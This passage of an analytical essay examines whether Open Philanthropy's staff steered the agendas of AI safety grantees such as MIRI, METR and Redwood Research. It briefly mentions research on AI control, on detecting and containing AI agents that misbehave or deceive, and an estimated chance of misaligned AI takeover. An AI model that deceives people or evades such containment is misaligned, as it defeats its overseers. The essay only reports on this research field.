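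None of these five tests is decisive alone. Early timing comes closest, because a later staff change can't have caused a shift unless the grantee saw it coming. Late timing proves little, because AI models were improving throughout these years and almost any shift would have followed some departure. The cost test is useful because it doesn't rely on what grantees say about their motives, though an organisation with large savings risks less than it seems to. A grantee that passes all five tests may still have shaped its research to suit an officer who stayed.

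### MIRI

MIRI did not need a large funder's staff to make it change direction, since it had done so several times before Open Philanthropy made its first AI grants in 2015. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to making such systems safe. According to MIRI's strategy update of early 2024, it then spent about six years building communities concerned with catastrophic risks, and from 2013 it concentrated on the theory that Dewey later doubted.

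In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to a more engineering-heavy programme. Dewey published his doubts about the older theory that same year, but the move does not appear to have been a response to him. He expected more from training AI systems on human examples and feedback, while MIRI's new programme looked for foundations for AI that did not depend on gradient descent, the long series of small adjustments by which nearly all modern AI systems learn.

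By the end of 2020 MIRI had given up on this programme as its main effort. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it, partly because progress seemed too slow for a field working to a deadline. Soares did not know whether the researchers had carried out the project badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

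MIRI announced its change of direction before Dewey, Olsson and Beckstead left Open Philanthropy in 2021. It had not just lost funding, as Open Philanthropy had recently made its largest grant yet to MIRI. MIRI told its supporters that its next projects were unlikely to resemble the directions popular elsewhere, which it would hardly have said if it were trying to please its main funder.

MIRI kept most of this research private, so outsiders cannot check that it failed. But the admission is credible, because an organisation that depends on donations gains little by announcing that its main project has failed.

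MIRI changed direction again in 2023, when it began to put policy and public communication above research. Its objective, according to *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024), was to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI explained that it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. The public and policymakers had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. Its examples included the reactions to an interview Yudkowsky gave in February 2023 and to his *TIME* article that March.

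Both came before Karnofsky stepped back from Open Philanthropy's leadership in July. However, the strategy changed over the course of the year, so the dates alone do not rule out a connection. MIRI's own leadership was also changing, and in October it announced that Malo Bourgon would become chief executive.

Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of the leading AI companies also warned publicly about extinction in 2023, though none of them relied on Open Philanthropy's grants. But the companies kept building more capable models, so shared alarm does not explain why MIRI wanted everyone to stop. The evidence did not persuade everyone at MIRI either. Lisa Thiergart, its research manager, added a dissent to the strategy update, arguing that MIRI could contribute more in the medium to long term through research, especially technical work that would help regulators set safety standards.

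The new strategy put MIRI's income at risk. MIRI (2024) reported in December 2024 that it did not know how many of the funders who had supported its research in 2019 would also pay for communications and policy. If the money proved harder to raise, it would have to change its plans drastically. But it had $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, and it thought its simpler new message might attract more donors. It had not needed a fundraiser for years, thanks partly to large donations in 2020 and 2021. Some of that money came from Open Philanthropy without conditions, so it helped to fund MIRI while it decided to change strategy.

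MIRI's older theoretical work also continued after the officers who had evaluated it left. MIRI did not try to expand the team doing this work, but the team stayed the same size through 2021 and 2022.

MIRI changed direction in both 2020 and 2023 because of how its leaders judged the evidence. The case for this is very strong for 2020, when the funder's staff had not yet left and funding was secure. It is a little weaker for 2023, but a grantee guided by its main funder's preferences would probably not have moved into work that the funder might refuse to support.

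### METR

METR, which tests what AI agents can do by themselves, grew out of the Alignment Research Center, a small organisation that studied how to align AI with human interests. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center* records a two-year Open Philanthropy grant of $1.25 million to the centre in November 2022, and Longterm Wiki also lists a grant of $265,000 from March that year. Both grants were general support, so the centre could spend them on testing agents or on its other work.

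METR now thanks more than a dozen foundations, funds and individual donors by name, but not Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving. The list is incomplete, and it includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund, to which Moskovitz has contributed, so some of his money may still reach METR indirectly. Even so, METR seems to depend on Open Philanthropy much less than MIRI did in 2020.

The funder's staff could also influence METR by advising it. An early version of METR's page on Holden Karnofsky, from when he was Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy, describes him as an unpaid adviser. According to the current page, he is no longer affiliated with METR. An adviser can suggest research without offering money for it, and such a suggestion would not appear in a grants database.

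The order of events still suggests that METR influenced the funder more than the funder influenced METR. METR was already testing autonomous AI when Cotra opened her funding call for tests of AI agents in late 2023, and she had discussed METR's tests in an interview with 80,000 Hours earlier that year. Karnofsky may have encouraged METR's early plans, in which case the influence ran both ways.

METR has also turned down money to protect its independence from the AI companies it assesses. Barnes, who founded METR, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that it had never taken payment from the leading companies for testing their models. METR competes with those companies for staff, and she said that a shortage of funds limited its recruitment to some degree. At the time, it was open to limited donations from the companies' individual employees, but it now refuses those too. It still relies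 on the companies for free access to their models. Because these refusals concern AI companies, they do not show how METR would respond to pressure from a foundation.

More recently METR has begun to study whether AI agents might do things that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them. It has good reason to ask new questions, because its tests no longer separate the best models. By March 2026, according to Coefficient Giving, AI models were completing so many of METR's tasks that it was struggling to keep measuring how long a task they could handle. METR has also removed the discovery of new security flaws in software from a list of things that AI systems will probably be able to do one day, because they can do that now.

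But METR's staff also changed. Cotra now works there, as does Ryan Greenblatt, formerly one of Redwood Research's leaders. Redwood's speciality is containing AI systems that misbehave, so Greenblatt may have strengthened METR's interest in that work, or he may have joined because METR was already interested.

AI companies are of little use as a comparison because METR's example was part of the reason they took up the subject. Many adopted safety policies built on an approach that METR had prototyped.

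METR's original agenda did not follow a change of staff at the funder, and its work continued after Karnofsky and Cotra both left their roles at Open Philanthropy. The recent broadening of METR's agenda looks like a response to more capable models, but we cannot tell how much its new staff contributed.

### Redwood Research

Redwood relied on Open Philanthropy far more heavily. In 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to Redwood totaling $9.42 million, with Beckstead as the investigator. In August 2022, after Karnofsky had taken over the larger technical grants, it added $10.7 million over 18 months, and it recommended another $5.3 million in 2023. All of this money, more than $25 million, was general support.

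During 2023 Redwood moved from its earlier projects, which included interpretability, to AI control, its current speciality. It published its first paper on the subject that December.

The timing fits almost any explanation. Beckstead had left two years earlier, and Karnofsky withdrew from the leadership in mid-2023. Cotra, who had made her first technical grants in late 2022, took charge of the whole technical portfolio in late 2023. The August 2022 grant to Redwood would have run out in early 2024, so Redwood was choosing its new direction when it would soon need more money. Because its grants were for general support, Redwood could spend them as it liked, but it had no guarantee of another.

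Redwood also listed Cotra as a member of its board while she led Open Philanthropy's technical grantmaking. A board member can discuss an organisation's plans long before it applies for a grant, and can also take its researchers' ideas back to the funder. Even if Cotra had no part in deciding Redwood's grants, her two roles make it very hard to work out who persuaded whom.

After finishing the first control paper, Redwood's leaders, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, seriously considered closing Redwood and going to work at AI companies. They could have earned a living without a foundation's approval, so their decision to continue suggests that they believed in the research, though it is weaker evidence of why they started it.

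Shlegeris and Greenblatt's views about AI are also a plausible motive for Redwood's change of direction. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, which the two recorded in 2025, Greenblatt put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 35 per cent. Anyone who believes this has a strong reason to study how to control such systems. But the conversation took place well over a year after the change, and people's beliefs also adapt to their work.

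AI companies faced a similar problem. Cotra pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AI systems increasingly in their own safety work, which makes it important to know when people can rely on those systems. They had this problem whatever Open Philanthropy's officers preferred. But some of the companies' interest in control may have come from Redwood's paper, so they are not an independent check on the funder's influence.

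Redwood continued to work on AI control after Cotra gave up the technical portfolio in 2024. Favaloro's team published its list of 21 research areas in early 2025, and its favourites included tests of systems for controlling AI. The $36 million grant followed that November. It paid for work on a subject that Redwood had chosen more than a year before the call, when someone else headed technical grants.

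Redwood's grants, dates and public statements about risk do not show why it first turned to control. Letters and board papers from 2022 and 2023 might settle the question, as Pauling's correspondence with Weaver partly did for an earlier case. Redwood kept the agenda after a change of officer, so it was probably not merely following one person's taste.

### Work that staff can assess

Critics of Open Philanthropy argue that researchers who need its money choose work that its staff find easy to assess. This could happen without any officer giving orders, because grantees notice which organisations gain or lose funding and plan accordingly. A busy officer can compare test scores much faster than arguments about how an ideal AI system should reason, so researchers who produce scores have an advantage. Surveys about pressure on grantees would probably miss this advantage.

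Some of the best support for the argument comes from the funder's own staff. In 2016 they could not judge MIRI's theory without commissioning outside reviews, and in 2025 Favaloro's team admitted favouring areas that its evaluators knew. Cotra has described using the application form for her call on AI agents to guide researchers towards the kind of test she wanted, and to push strongly for harder and more realistic tasks. When she knew a subject well, she also liked to work out the best version of a researcher's idea "by the lights of my goals" and pitch it to them.

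This is redirection, although it is open and friendly and the researcher can refuse. Even when the researcher accepts, the change of subject may be small. At least two of the grants from Cotra's call went to professors who develop AI agents, and they would hardly have had to leave their field to test agents.

Other parts of the critics' case are weaker. One critic had the impression that FAR.AI, a safety laboratory in California, resented pressure from Open Philanthropy to train newcomers instead of doing research it thought important. That would be a clear example of redirection, but the report is second-hand. The same critic guessed, without much confidence, that Redwood could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy, but this was wrong. A commenter suggested that Karnofsky's withdrawal had made the funder more cautious about controversial grantees. The timing fits, but Good Ventures'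 decision to leave some areas explains several of the cuts more directly.

Advances in language models are another possible explanation for the field's move towards experiments, because they affected researchers whether or not they took the funder's money. Before capable models existed, researchers who worried that an AI system might deceive its users could do little more than theorise. Once models could use tools and write out their reasoning, researchers could look for deception directly. Companies paid their own staff to do this work, and university researchers could use many of the same models. Berger attributes the growth of technical grants in 2025 to a common cause of this kind.

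Many company researchers have a connection with the funder, which weakens the reply. In 2019, Open Philanthropy made its first grant, of $250,000, to the programme that became MATS. The first cohort under its present format had five fellows, and MATS now trains about 100 at a time. MATS reports that more than 80 per cent of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security, and Berger writes that they make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies. A company researcher who takes no money from the funder may therefore still have learned the field in a programme that the funder paid for. Companies also have commercial reasons to study language models, since they sell them.

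Improvements in language models probably explain most of the shift towards experimenting on them. One funder's staff could not have caused it, because it happened in so many places, including companies that spend far more than any foundation. The critics' argument is more convincing as an explanation of which experiments grantees choose and why so little money remains for conceptual work, which faced a high bar in the 2025 call. But the funder's preferences do not explain every decision to abandon other approaches. MIRI's funding was secure when its leaders lost hope in their attempt to avoid standard machine learning.

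### Hiring from grantees

Coefficient Giving recruited several people from AI safety organisations in 2026, and they may bring those organisations' ideas into its grantmaking. Three of them had founded or built up research groups, though it is unclear whether all of those groups were grantees.

| Recruit | Earlier organisation | Was it a grantee? | New post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erin Robertson | Arcadia Impact | Yes | Associate program officer, technical AI safety |
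| Ben Goldhaber | FAR.AI and the Future of Life Foundation | FAR.AI was | Program officer, Short Timelines Special Projects |
| Rohan Subramani | Aether | Unclear | Senior program associate, Short Timelines Special Projects |

Robertson is the clearest case. She founded and co-directed Arcadia Impact, a London charity that trains and supports people entering AI safety. It grew from two employees to more than 20 in three and a half years, according to Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *Arcadia Impact* records a grant of $405,254 in November 2023 for student groups and a shared office. A grant of about $1.64 million followed, and Open Philanthropy's *Arcadia Impact EA and AI Group Support in London* lists its purposes as an office, local groups and AI safety programmes. Robertson ran one of these programmes, LASR Labs, which helps people move into AI safety research. Open Philanthropy's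 *LASR Labs Fellowship Program* records a separate grant of about $289,000 for it.

These three grants total about $2.3 million. They came from the budget for recruiting and training people, not from the technical team that Robertson joined in May 2026. The technical team therefore had not been funding her research before it hired her, although it may have known her work well. She had also helped start a research team at Arcadia, so she could bring views about research as well as training.

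Goldhaber had built up a research hub at FAR.AI, and Coefficient Giving also mentions his work founding new organisations at the Future of Life Foundation. FAR.AI received commitments of more than $30 million from several funders in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving among the main ones. But Goldhaber's new job concerns the governance of AI companies. If Coefficient Giving starts making more grants on that subject, FAR.AI's technical research is unlikely to be the reason.

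Subramani founded and led Aether, an independent group that works on the safety of AI agents built on language models. Coefficient Giving's *Rohan Subramani* also lists earlier research at MATS, which the foundation has supported since MATS began. It is uncertain whether Aether ever received the foundation's money. If it did not, Subramani's appointment could still bring in outside ideas, but it would not be a case of a grantee influencing its funder.

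All three recruits arrived in April or May 2026, too recently for the portfolio to show their influence, and two hold fairly junior posts. The foundation presumably chose them in part because their views suited work it already wanted to do, so a later move towards their interests would not prove that they had caused it. To show reverse influence, a researcher would need to find a subject that the recruits' organisations had taken up first and that the foundation began to fund only after hiring them.

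METR's tests of agents and Redwood's work on control come closer to meeting that standard, although neither laboratory needed to send anyone to the funder. Each was working on its subject before Open Philanthropy called for proposals on it. Some people have also moved from the funder to research organisations. After Cotra, Davidson and Carlsmith left in 2025, Berger wrote that organisations such as METR and Forethought could be excellent places for the big-picture research they had done, and that Coefficient Giving could support some of it. Grantees may therefore take up questions that the funder's staff once chose for themselves.

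### Berger's warning

Berger warned against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors" and defended part of the foundation's older approach, under which it funds any opportunity that does enough good for its cost, whoever thought of it. That approach lets grantees use knowledge of their own work that the foundation lacks.

Berger recalls that in its early years the foundation lacked strategic clarity about AI, and so gave grantees a lot of flexibility to explore different approaches. MIRI benefited from this flexibility, and Redwood received general support even after the foundation had begun to form firmer views. Their histories are therefore a poor guide to how freely grantees would choose their research if their funder already had a plan when they applied.

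Organisations that disagree with Coefficient Giving should at least have more options for funding elsewhere. Manifund expected Longview Philanthropy to give $350 million to AI safety in 2026, nearly six times as much as the year before. But a founder who responds to Coefficient Giving's public search may start with an idea that one of its grantmakers has already endorsed. Such a new organisation has no earlier agenda, so nobody can say that the funder redirected it. If that grantmaker left and the organisation had to decide whether to continue, the champion test would be the first test to apply.
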